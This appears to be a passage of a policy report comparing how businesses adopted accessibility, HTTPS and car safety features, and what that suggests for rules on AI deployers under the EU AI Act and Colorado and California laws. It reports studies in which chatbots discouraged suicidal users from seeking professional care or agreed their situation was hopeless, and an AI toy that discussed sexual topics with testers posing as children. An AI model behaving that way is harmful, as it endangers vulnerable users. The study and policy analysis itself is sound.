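Tests from mid-2026 suggest serious problems remained after the New York and California laws took effect. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play six fictional people with suicidal thoughts or plans in 960 conversations with publicly available chatbots. A second model flagged harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as discouraging professional care or agreeing that the situation was hopeless.

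Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and general chatbots averaged 5.0. Among the general chatbots, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, and xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, the same as the best companion configuration. These companies sell similar products in the same country, so legal pressure can't explain most of the difference between them. Each company's own priorities seem to matter a great deal.

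The researchers asked clinical and other experts to approve the definitions of harmful behaviour, but this step did not test whether the second model applied them correctly. The fictional users also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, which some chatbots may handle less well. The study did not measure compliance with SB 243, and a company could have the protocol the law requires and still have a chatbot that responds badly over a long conversation.

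Other recent evidence is mixed. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier versions to explicit statements about suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Much of the improvement may come from better models, and a deployer can get that benefit just by switching to a newer one.

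Smaller apps are the most relevant case and the least studied. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. The study examined five of the most popular and found manipulative design in all of them. When users closed a chat in HiWaifu, for example, the app suggested similar characters to talk to. SB 243, by contrast, requires a reminder every three hours for known minors to take a break. Safeguards of this kind reduce the time customers spend in the app, so they cost its owner more than labeling a checkout button would cost a shop.

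Nobody appears to have checked a broad sample of these apps against SB 243. A first check would be fairly easy. Operators must publish their crisis protocols, so researchers could look for them on each app's website, as the Cornell students looked for hiring audits. They would have less trouble than the students did deciding which companies the law covers, because its definition depends on what the chatbot can do.

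### Developers, app stores, insurers and customers

Model developers can impose duties by contract where the law imposes none. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for example, requires businesses to tell users of a public-facing chatbot that they are dealing with an AI. Such a rule can cover the customer-service chatbots that most state laws exempt. The developer can enforce it by cutting off access to the model, which could shut down a small business's product overnight.

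OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy in November 2025 after the consumer group PIRG reported that the company's AI teddy bear, which ran on an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual topics and dangerous objects with testers posing as children. FoloToy stopped selling the toy, carried out what it called a safety audit and resumed sales within two weeks. In January 2024, OpenAI had suspended the start-up Delphi soon after the Washington Post reported on its chatbot, which imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

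In both cases the deployer lost access quickly, but only after an outsider publicised the problem. Enforcement that depends on publicity works poorly for an ordinary chatbot on an insurance website, which attracts less attention than a talking teddy bear. A developer can scan the text that passes through its model, but it usually can't see whether the customer's chat window displays a notice. It also earns money from the businesses it would have to suspend. Developers of open models have even less control, because they can't withdraw a model that has already been downloaded. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that even firms renting a model sometimes ignore licence terms, such as a requirement to credit its developer.

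App stores can refuse an app. Google's store requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. This helps after something has gone wrong, but the requirement doesn't specify what app makers should prevent. All five companion apps in the study by Rauh and colleagues were available in the store, including one whose opening screen displayed character descriptions suggesting incest. California will soon give app stores a larger role by requiring them to pass a user's age bracket to the app. An app maker that receives this signal can no longer claim not to know a user's age.

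Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their coverage. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives deployers some incentive to be careful, because they must pay for any harm themselves. Insurers could in theory demand safeguards before covering a business, as they demand sprinklers in a warehouse, but an insurer that won't pay for AI harms has no reason to inspect the chatbot or explain what a good safeguard would look like.

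Corporate customers probably have more influence, at least over what they ask about. In the AI Agent Index, 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, many of them data security certificates, while only half referred to an AI safety framework. Companies buying software have asked for security certificates for years, and a supplier without one can lose the sale. Few buyers seem to ask for safety test results for the agent itself, and few suppliers publish any.

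## What the cases share, and how far they carry over to AI

The table lists the main cases. Their outcomes are measured differently, so percentages are not comparable across rows.

| Case | Legal regime | Who had to act | Cost per unit | Who benefited | Who checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, 1989 | None | Networks and stations | $1,000–2,000 an hour | Deaf viewers, language learners | Viewers | Nearly all network prime time, 6% of stations' local news |
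| Captions, 2002 | Mandate, partly phased in | Networks and stations | $800–2,500 an hour in 1996 | The same | Viewers | Uncaptioned network programmes rare |
| Audio description, 2000 | None | Commercial broadcasters | $2,000–4,000 an hour | Blind viewers | Viewers | None |
| Audio description since 2012 | Mandate for a quota | Nine networks | About $4,000 an hour | Blind viewers | Viewers | Broadcasters met the quota, with a small margin |
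| Commercial websites | General duty and lawsuits in the US | Site owners | A few words or a colour value per fault | Disabled customers | Plaintiffs | 95.9% of home pages worldwide fail a scan |
| US federal agencies | Mandate without fines | Agencies | Unknown | Disabled staff and public | Mostly the agencies | 37% of most viewed pages conform |
| British public bodies | Mandate with inspections | Councils and others | Unknown | Disabled residents | Inspectors | Under 1% passed at first, then owners fixed 53% of listed faults |
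| Norwegian companies, 2018 | Mandate with fines, few inspections | Site owners | Unknown | Disabled customers | Regulator | Sites passed 57% of tests |
| Android apps, 2019–21 | General duty at most | App makers | A word or two per button | Blind users | Hardly anyone | 55.6% of images unlabelled |
| Blockbuster games | None for most settings | Large studios | Unknown | Disabled players and many others | Reviewers | Dozens of settings in leading titles |
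| New York hiring audits | Mandate enforced on complaint | Employers | One audit per tool a year | Job applicants | City agency | Audits found for 18 of 391 employers |
| AI images, 2025 | Duty not yet in force | Image apps | Little | The public | Researchers | Hidden marks in 28% of apps using another firm's model, 80% of the rest |

### Patterns and their exceptions

Businesses most often adopted a feature voluntarily when it cost little compared with the product's budget and people outside the intended group wanted it too. Prime-time captions met both conditions. Asian and Latino Americans bought nearly 40% of caption decoders in the late 1980s, according to *A New Civil Right*, perhaps because captions help people learn English. The FCC's 1996 report to Congress, *Closed Captioning and Video Description of Video Programming*, noted that subscription channels such as HBO and Cinemax seemed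 to believe captions won them customers. Audio description was also cheap compared with a drama's budget, but few sighted viewers wanted it and no commercial broadcaster offered it. Online shops don't fit this pattern. Disabled customers would pay them directly and many repairs are simple, yet their home pages are still among the least accessible.

The FCC's 1996 report also offers some evidence that networks captioned more once televisions had built-in decoders. In 1989 few daytime programmes had captions. By July 1996, before the FCC had written its captioning rules, the national networks captioned virtually all of their news, children's and daytime programmes, and 50 to 60 million homes could display the captions. The larger audience probably encouraged voluntary captioning, but the Department of Education was paying about 40% of the cost of all captioning, and Congress had been considering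 a mandate since at least 1995. Cable was far behind, with 5–10% of basic cable programming captioned in 1993, according to Gallaudet University's *Closed Captioning*.

Mandates usually raised adoption to about the required level and no further, though CBS now provides far more audio description than its quota requires. They worked quickly in television, where every viewer could tell whether a network had complied. They had less effect on federal agencies' documents and New York's hiring tools, which outsiders can't easily inspect. But visibility was not enough by itself. Anyone could have scanned the British public websites that failed their first inspection, yet most of their owners made repairs only after an inspector sent them a list of faults. American plaintiffs also tell owners about faults, but close to half of recent lawsuits are against companies that had been sued before.

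Site owners did better with features they could set once, such as the page's language, than with those that needed repeated work, such as image descriptions, though faint text is an exception.

These results support the premise that adoption differs measurably between legal regimes, but the evidence on what businesses do under a mandate is much stronger than the evidence on what they do without any law. Most of the businesses that had no duty were large, such as television networks and leading games studios. American website owners and app makers always faced some risk of a discrimination claim. The closest example of a small business with no duty at all is the local television station of 1989. Many AI deployers are small businesses with no specific duty, so evidence about such businesses would be the most useful, but these cases provide little of it.

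### Who is harmed

The comparison also assumes that AI deployers have similar incentives to website owners, who pay for a feature that mostly benefits other people. A recent change on the web suggests that it matters a great deal who those people are. Jonathan Zong and Frank Elavsky, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), observe that web developers are now adapting sites for AI "readers" after largely ignoring disabled people with similar needs. They call this close to the inverse of the "curb cut effect", in which a feature built for disabled people ends up helping everyone. Their article in Tech Policy Press adds that disabled activists won the original curb cuts, the ramps between pavement and road, through protest and lawsuits. Zong and Elavsky give no count of the sites being adapted, and the 2026 scan found that errors per page had risen. But if they are right, many owners could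 have done this work earlier and started only when it served visitors who were more valuable to them.

AI safeguards protect a wider range of people than accessibility features do. Some protect the deployer or its customers, such as a check that stops a shop's chatbot from inventing discounts or one that catches wrong safety advice. Deployers are more likely to adopt these than the accessibility evidence suggests. They are less likely to adopt safeguards that mainly protect people who may never buy from them, such as a hidden mark on a generated picture that might deceive strangers, or a bias audit that protects job applicants. Businesses have more reason to adopt accessibility features than these, because a blind shopper who can't use a website is still a potential customer.

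### What outsiders can see

Some AI safeguards are harder to check from outside than web accessibility. Anyone can scan a checkout page for a missing label, and a notice in a chat window is just as easy to check. But a tester has to trigger a crisis protocol to see it, and outsiders may never see a weekly review of conversations or a limit on which customer records an AI agent can open. Customers can't reward a company for safeguards they can't see, so voluntary adoption is less likely than for accessibility. The difference may be small, because easy scanning has done little to make websites accessible. Poor visibility probably matters more once there is a law, since regulators and plaintiffs then have to prove that a safeguard is missing.

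However, AI failures can be much more visible than accessibility failures. Most sighted customers never notice a button that a screen reader can't identify, but anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer. This visibility makes deployers more likely to adopt safeguards against embarrassing replies. But it gives employers no reason to audit their screening software, because a rejected applicant has no visible evidence of a biased score to share.

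### Rare harms, insurance and liability

An inaccessible shop can turn away customers every week, but most AI deployers will never experience the worst harm their safeguards could prevent, such as a chatbot contributing to a death. A small firm could not pay for that harm if it occurred.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing $5 million of harm, and that a safeguard costing $500 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 million / 5,000, or $1,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth its price to society. But a firm with only $200,000 to lose has an expected loss of $200,000 / 5,000, or $40 a year, which gives it little financial reason to spend the $500. A company that could pay the whole $5 million has a financial reason to buy the safeguard, provided a court would hold it liable. Severe harms therefore make adoption more likely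 among large deployers and less likely among small ones.

Insurers could correct this by charging less to businesses with good safeguards, but many seem more interested in avoiding the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees insurers increasingly applying to state regulators to use Verisk's new standard exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force by August, though we can't tell from this figure how many businesses they affect. An exclusion makes a business more careful only if it knows about the exclusion, and *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) describes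 brokers urging clients to check their cover, which suggests that some don't know.

European liability law is adding pressure. From 9 December 2026, EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a business supplying software commercially is liable for damage from a defect even if the business was not at fault, and that failing to issue a security update can trigger that liability. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), this makes a company selling an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

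Makers of AI toys or health apps will therefore have a stronger legal reason to adopt safeguards than most website owners had. The rules do little about a chatbot that misquotes a fare. They also depend on national laws, and Austria's government had not put its bill to parliament five days before the deadline. The EU withdrew a separate proposal for an AI liability directive, which left gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers these gaps in a conversation with a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing AI liability rules back.

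### Defaults set by a few developers

Nearly all of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index ran on models from three developers. If those developers train their models to respond well to a suicidal user, thousands of deployers get that safeguard without having to decide to adopt it. This concentration makes adoption more likely than websites' record on accessibility suggests, at least for safeguards that a developer can build into the model. It helps less with safeguards that depend on the deployer's staff, such as having someone take over a conversation.

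The web has some concentration too, but it has not been enough to make sites accessible. WordPress ran 24% of the home pages in WebAIM's 2025 sample, and those pages had about as many accessibility errors as the average home page. WordPress could give a quarter of leading websites a better default, but their owners would still choose the theme, colours and pictures. Businesses that build on open models have similar freedom, which may be why so many of their image apps had no detectable mark even when the model's developer used one.

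### Safeguards that get in the way

A shop doesn't lose sales by labelling a button, but a deployer can lose business by using strict filters and break reminders, and having an employee approve each reply delays responses. Deployers are therefore less likely to adopt such safeguards than the accessibility cases would suggest, and they have a reason to switch off the ones that come with the product.

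Accessibility offers a hint of how businesses treat features that conflict with what they want. Pale grey text and missing keyboard outlines are very common, and both are largely matters of taste. If site owners will put a page's appearance ahead of some visitors' ability to use it, many AI deployers will presumably put revenue ahead of a safeguard that reduces it.

### Website encryption, seat belts and automatic brakes

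Someone who expects deployers to do very little could have picked accessibility because it supports that view. Measured adoption of other safety features is more varied.

Encryption is the closest comparison because website owners decided whether to adopt it, as they do with accessibility. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or change the page. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS protected roughly 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020. Accessibility has never improved that quickly.

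WeLiveSecurity (2018) attributes the spread of HTTPS to two main causes. Companies such as Google pressed site owners to switch, and the digital certificates that HTTPS requires became free and easy to install. Helme, a security researcher, cites Firefox data showing that growth in HTTPS use rose from about one percentage point every four months to one a month after the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates. In 2018 Chrome started showing visitors a "Not secure" label on unencrypted sites. Even before that, the number of the top 100 sites using HTTPS by default had risen from 37 to 71 in a single year, according to Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*.

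The comparison somewhat favours encryption. Measuring adoption by page loads gives extra weight to popular sites, and a site's owner or hosting company does much of the work only once. Progress has also largely stopped since 2020. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of the remaining organisations the switch isn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google planned that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site for the first time.

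Seat belts are a reason not to rely on self-interest. Drivers benefit most from their own belts, and American regulators had required belts in new cars since 1968, but only 11% of drivers wore them in 1980. The share was 49% in 1990, according to the Marist Poll, which links much of the increase to state laws and fines. Use among adults in front seats reached 91.3% in 2025. In New York, belt use rose from 16% before the state's law to 57% three months after it took effect, then fell to 46% by the ninth month, according to the CDC, the American public health agency.

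The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found that early advertising campaigns had been largely ineffective. Enforcement mattered even among states with laws. In 2002 belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% elsewhere. The report also describes a device in 1974 cars that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. In one study, 59% of drivers wore belts in those cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that only had a buzzer and a light. But many drivers disconnected the device, and Congress barred the regulator from requiring it. Drivers are not businesses, but deployers can similarly disable a developer's safeguard.

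Automatic emergency braking is a case where voluntary adoption succeeded. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, announced that 20 carmakers had pledged to fit the system to nearly all new cars. These carmakers held more than 99% of the American market (IIHS 2016). Only four of them had made the system standard on more than half of their 2017 models, according to NHTSA. By late 2020 ten had met the target early, but five still fitted the system to less than half of their vehicles (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). In the production year that ended in August 2023, all 20 fitted it to at least 95% of the light vehicles covered by the pledge.

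Few AI deployers work under the conditions that carmakers faced when they pledged to fit automatic brakes. Only 20 carmakers were involved, IIHS published each one's progress by name, and safety ratings rewarded those that fitted the brakes. The regulator could also have imposed a rule, and in 2023 it proposed one stricter than the pledge. Even so, IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that General Motors had fitted the brakes to 98% of its lighter vehicles but only 6% of those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, which had a later deadline. Television networks likewise met their audio description quota and did little more.

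### The optimist's case

An optimist can argue that companies have much stronger commercial reasons to make AI safe than they had to make websites accessible. A chatbot that gives bad answers annoys ordinary customers and creates work for the staff who have to correct it. Corporate buyers already ask for security certificates and could ask for safety tests too. Deployers are also liable under laws that were not written for AI, as Air Canada found. Before any state law on companion chatbots was in force, general assistants tested with fictional teenagers in trouble usually referred them to a specific service. The spread of encryption shows that many website owners will adopt a safeguard once it is free and customers can see when it is missing.

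Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make a policy argument for this view. They accept that voluntary standards are only a "second-best" solution, but consider them the most promising one because practical constraints rule out ideal regulation. WCAG fits their argument poorly, because it came from an open process and most website owners still don't meet it. Other technical standards often spread because a product that ignores them won't work with other products. But a website without image descriptions still works for most visitors, and a chatbot without a crisis protocol still works for most users.

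### The pessimist's case

The pessimist argues that businesses neglected accessibility even though it was easy to improve. Many of the repairs were cheap, anyone could check them, they did not reduce sales, and some owners faced lawsuits, but most home pages still have simple faults. Many AI safeguards cost more and are harder to check, so the pessimist expects even lower adoption without a mandate. The direct evidence on AI offers some support for this view. Most image apps built on another company's model did not mark their images, and companion chatbots rarely referred the fictional teenagers to a specific service.

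Deployers can't count on developers to provide the safeguards for them either. An article in Lawfare argues that competition between AI laboratories is producing a "race to the bottom on safety". If so, their models may come with fewer safeguards. Existing liability law is also a weak threat when victims, such as rejected job applicants, can't tell what happened.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that accessibility sets an upper limit. That assumption is reasonable for bias audits and hidden marks, which protect people who may never deal with the business again, but much less so for a retailer's filter against abusive replies, which protects the retailer's own reputation and often comes with the model. Crisis protocols are harder to predict because a failure can have tragic results for a customer and cause a scandal for the company, but a company with a small app may expect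 neither.

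## What the record suggests for rules on AI deployers

Legislators in Europe and the United States have written rules for AI deployers, but most of the demanding ones don't apply yet, so regulators still have time to learn from the record on accessibility.

### The law in December 2026

| Rule | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
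| AI Act: labels on deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: machine-readable marks on AI output | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado: automated decisions | Developer and deployer | 1 January 2027 |
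| California: automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law | 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the AI Act's heaviest duties on deployers, which concern high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to endanger people, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

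These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the change appeared in the EU's legal gazette on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

Even after the new dates, the high-risk rules won't cover a system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly. A vendor can also keep selling new copies of the old design. Norway's web rules made a similar distinction between new and existing sites in 2014, and took more than six years to cover every site. Software changes more often than machines, so many AI products may quickly lose this exemption for older systems. Public authorities and their providers must comply by August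 2030 even if their systems haven't changed.

A milder duty applies to deployers in general. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

Accessibility is itself a requirement for high-risk AI. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* explains that providers must meet the EU's two accessibility directives, and a recital quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* says they should do so "by design". The 2026 amendments postponed this requirement along with the others.

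Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The law firm Lathrop GPM says businesses had objected to its duties to manage risks and assess impacts. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, relies more on disclosure. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Deployers must notify people before using it. If the outcome is unfavourable, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

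Colorado's Act avoids one weakness of New York City's hiring law, which required an audit from only one of the two employers in the earlier résumé-software example. In Colorado, a score counts if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, so the Act would probably cover both employers. Each employer would still decide for itself whether its score meets that test.

Federal politicians have tried to displace state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

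The AI company xAI also sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Mills describes enforcement as suspended, but it is unclear how a suit over a repealed law would affect its replacement. In *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the Colorado and California rules to take effect on 1 January.

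If Congress displaced state laws without imposing duties of its own, deployers would mainly face general laws on discrimination, negligence and deception. American website owners have long been in a similar position, and most of their home pages still have simple accessibility faults.

### Developers' defaults or deployers' duties

A law could require AI developers to ship a safeguard switched on, much as Congress required caption chips in televisions.

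The EU has done something similar for non-consensual intimate images. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them unless it has adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks this ban only by using a system to make such images, so an advertising agency that uses an image generator for ordinary work is not responsible under the ban for a filter the provider left out.

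This division makes sense when the provider can build the safeguard once for everyone. It works less well when the safeguard depends on the deployer's own staff or when the deployer can switch it off.

The television manufacturers' objection to caption chips is stronger here. A strict content filter could block legitimate work by a novelist or a medical researcher, so deployers with a good reason need some way to change a mandatory default.

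Deployers also need information from developers, as New York employers found when vendors withheld data for bias audits. Colorado's Act requires developers to describe a tool's intended uses, known risks and limitations, and explain how to monitor it. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay its share.

### A named standard or a general duty

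A named standard such as WCAG lets owners and inspectors apply the same requirements. This is a good reason to specify a test for any safeguard that is easy to define, such as a notice telling customers they are talking to AI.

However, a late standard can delay a duty that depends on it. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards supporting the high-risk rules, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The chatbot disclosure duty started on schedule without a harmonised standard, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared less than two weeks beforehand.

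Standards also go out of date, as the version of WCAG in the American federal rules has. A chatbot test written in 2024 may already miss the risks of agents that can change customer records. A general duty of care adapts more easily, but a small business may not know what the duty requires until something has gone wrong. The EU's ban on intimate-image generators is meant to avoid both problems. It lists possible safeguards, such as filters and abuse detection, which count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk.

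A sensible compromise would be to name a minimum test, revise it on a fixed schedule and keep a general duty to address harms the test doesn't cover. Deployers would know what to do first, but passing the test wouldn't excuse them from dealing with an obvious danger.

### Inspectors or complaints

The clearest lesson is that complaints alone reveal few failures. British inspectors prompted repairs on hundreds of public websites that hardly anyone had complained about, and New York City received almost no complaints about hiring tools.

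Colorado has funded little capacity for inspections. Only the attorney general enforces the Act's disclosure rules, and the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. The law covers employers, lenders, landlords and insurers. It starts halfway through that budget year, and the attorney general's office has other staff, but the office will probably have to rely on complaints and prominent cases.

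The main objection to inspection is that an inspector can't see from outside whether, for example, an employee considers the evidence before approving a score. The logs that European deployers must keep, along with their duty to cooperate with regulators, should make that easier to investigate. Inspectors will still need technical staff, and visiting every small business would be far too expensive. Random selection, as in Britain, would at least keep businesses from avoiding inspection by publishing nothing.

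### Lawsuits and time to cure

Private lawsuits reach businesses that a small agency never would, and an administration can't stop them by declining to enforce a law. But there is little evidence that the American website cases led to lasting repairs.

Damages give injured people a reason to sue over a harm that has already ended. They also attract lawyers to faults that are easy to find in bulk, unless the law requires plaintiffs to show an injury, as California's companion-chatbot law does. A legislature could allow suits without damages, as the ADA does, and require a public repair plan and a retest before the case closes. Plaintiffs' lawyers would still need to recover their fees, or few would take these cases.

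Colorado chose neither version and created no new private right of action. Before suing a business, the attorney general must give it 60 days to cure the violation if a cure is possible. As in Missouri, a business could wait for a notice before looking for problems, but businesses that violate the Act knowingly or repeatedly can lose the cure period, and the cure provision expires in 2030.

From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many cure periods the office offered and how many businesses missed them. American website lawsuits have never produced such figures. The reports could show how private businesses respond to a regulator's notice, which the British results can't.

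### Public buyers and small firms

Governments can require safeguards in what they buy without regulating every business. American federal agencies do this with accessibility, but they ask for accessible products more often than they check whether the products they receive are accessible. An AI purchasing rule should therefore fund testing as well as paperwork.

The AI Act includes a simpler check. Once the high-risk duties apply, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't. Officials can look this up in minutes, and a vendor that hasn't registered its system loses the sale. However, registration doesn't prove that the safeguards work, and the rule doesn't affect vendors that sell only to private customers.

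It is harder to decide how rules should treat small firms. The European Accessibility Act exempts the smallest service businesses, while Article 26 of the AI Act and Colorado's new law have no general exemption based on size. The AI Act does cap fines at a lower level for small firms, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For transparency breaches, the cap is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so a business with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €30,000.

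Exempting small firms saves them money, but they often have the weakest incentive to prevent severe harm. It would usually be better to give the vendor most of the work and leave the small firm only the few tasks that the vendor can't do.

### A clinic's scheduling chatbot

Suppose a clinic with six employees buys a scheduling chatbot from a vendor, which built it on a large developer's model. One evening a patient asks for the next free appointment and mentions that he has had chest pain since lunch. The chatbot books him for Thursday. With a simple safeguard, it would have told him to call the emergency number.

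Under EU law, the vendor must design the chatbot so that patients know it is AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). The clinic's own duty is to support its staff's understanding of AI. If the clinic had commissioned the chatbot and launched it under its own name, it could count as the provider and have the disclosure duty itself. Ordinary appointment booking isn't a high-risk use, but a chatbot sold to sort emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk and face much stricter rules.

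Colorado's Act does not cover routine scheduling decisions. It also exempts most of what a clinic does if the clinic is subject to federal health privacy law. Such a clinic need only give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and can include the notice with other paperwork. Neither of these laws specifically requires the emergency message, though an injured patient might still have a claim under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

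Each design would treat the clinic differently if a legislature applied it to this safeguard:

| Design | What the clinic must do | Who would notice a failure | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default required of the developer or vendor | Leave the emergency message on | Vendor, if it tests | One correction for all its customers |
| Duty on each deployer | Set up and check its own message | Staff or a patient | Depends on enforcement |
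| Named standard | Pass a published set of test messages | Anyone who runs the test | A clear breach, even with no injury |
| General duty of care | Take reasonable precautions | Injured patient | A court decides what was reasonable |
| Inspection and retest | Repair listed faults by a deadline | Inspector | Second test, then a penalty |
| Complaints alone | Respond if someone complains | Patient who blames the chatbot | Perhaps an investigation |
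| Lawsuits with damages | Prevent harm or pay for it | Patient and lawyer | Probably a settlement |
| Lawsuits without damages, after a cure period | Repair within the period | Patient willing to send a notice | No suit if the repair works |
| Public buyer's requirement | Choose a tested product to keep a public contract | Buyer, if it checks | Loss of the contract |
| Small-firm exemption | Nothing specific | Perhaps nobody | Only general law applies |

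A patient whose condition worsens overnight may never connect it with the chatbot, so complaints and lawsuits would probably miss most failures. An inspector could find these failures by sending the chatbot a few messages about chest pain, breathing trouble or an overdose. Because chatbots vary their answers, the inspector would need to send each message more than once and also try different wordings.

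The clinic probably couldn't fix the product, but the vendor could. If hundreds of clinics use the same chatbot, one inspection and one order to the vendor could protect patients at all of them. Norway's regulator has similarly ordered suppliers to repair software that many municipalities use. The clinic would still handle the tasks specific to it, such as entering the right telephone number and checking the message after each update. This division of duties suits the clinic better than requiring it to write its own safety policy, which it would probably copy from a template.

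### The case against mandates

Business groups have objected in Colorado, where the attorney general is writing rules to accompany the new Act. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses need at least twelve months after the final rules appear to comply. The draft keeps the January start date. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this doesn't bind future enforcement. Technology and banking groups also complained about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

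On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. A lawyer from EPIC also testified at the October hearing.

The Chamber's best point is that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Justice Department's estimates for its web accessibility rule were uncertain, but they gave both sides figures to debate. The Chamber's request for more time is weaker, because repeated postponements reward businesses that waited to comply.

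*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real". If this is right, the same difficulties will return when the delay ends in late 2027. The EU could instead use the delay to test the duties on volunteers and drop those that produce only documents.

There is a serious risk that businesses will comply only on paper, as the New York audit based on random scores showed. Colorado's law depends heavily on notices and explanations, which a business can copy from a form without changing its decisions. Testing a sample of decisions or conversations is a better check than collecting policies, though it costs the regulator more.

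Legal duties can also lead organisations to withdraw something useful, as Berkeley did with its recorded lectures. Nobody appears to have counted how many AI features businesses have withdrawn for this reason.

A law should lead to some withdrawals, such as the removal of a hiring tool that nobody can show to be fair. But if the clinic switched off its chatbot because compliance cost too much, patients would have to book by telephone during office hours. That would be especially hard on a deaf patient, who might have found the chatbot the easiest way to book.
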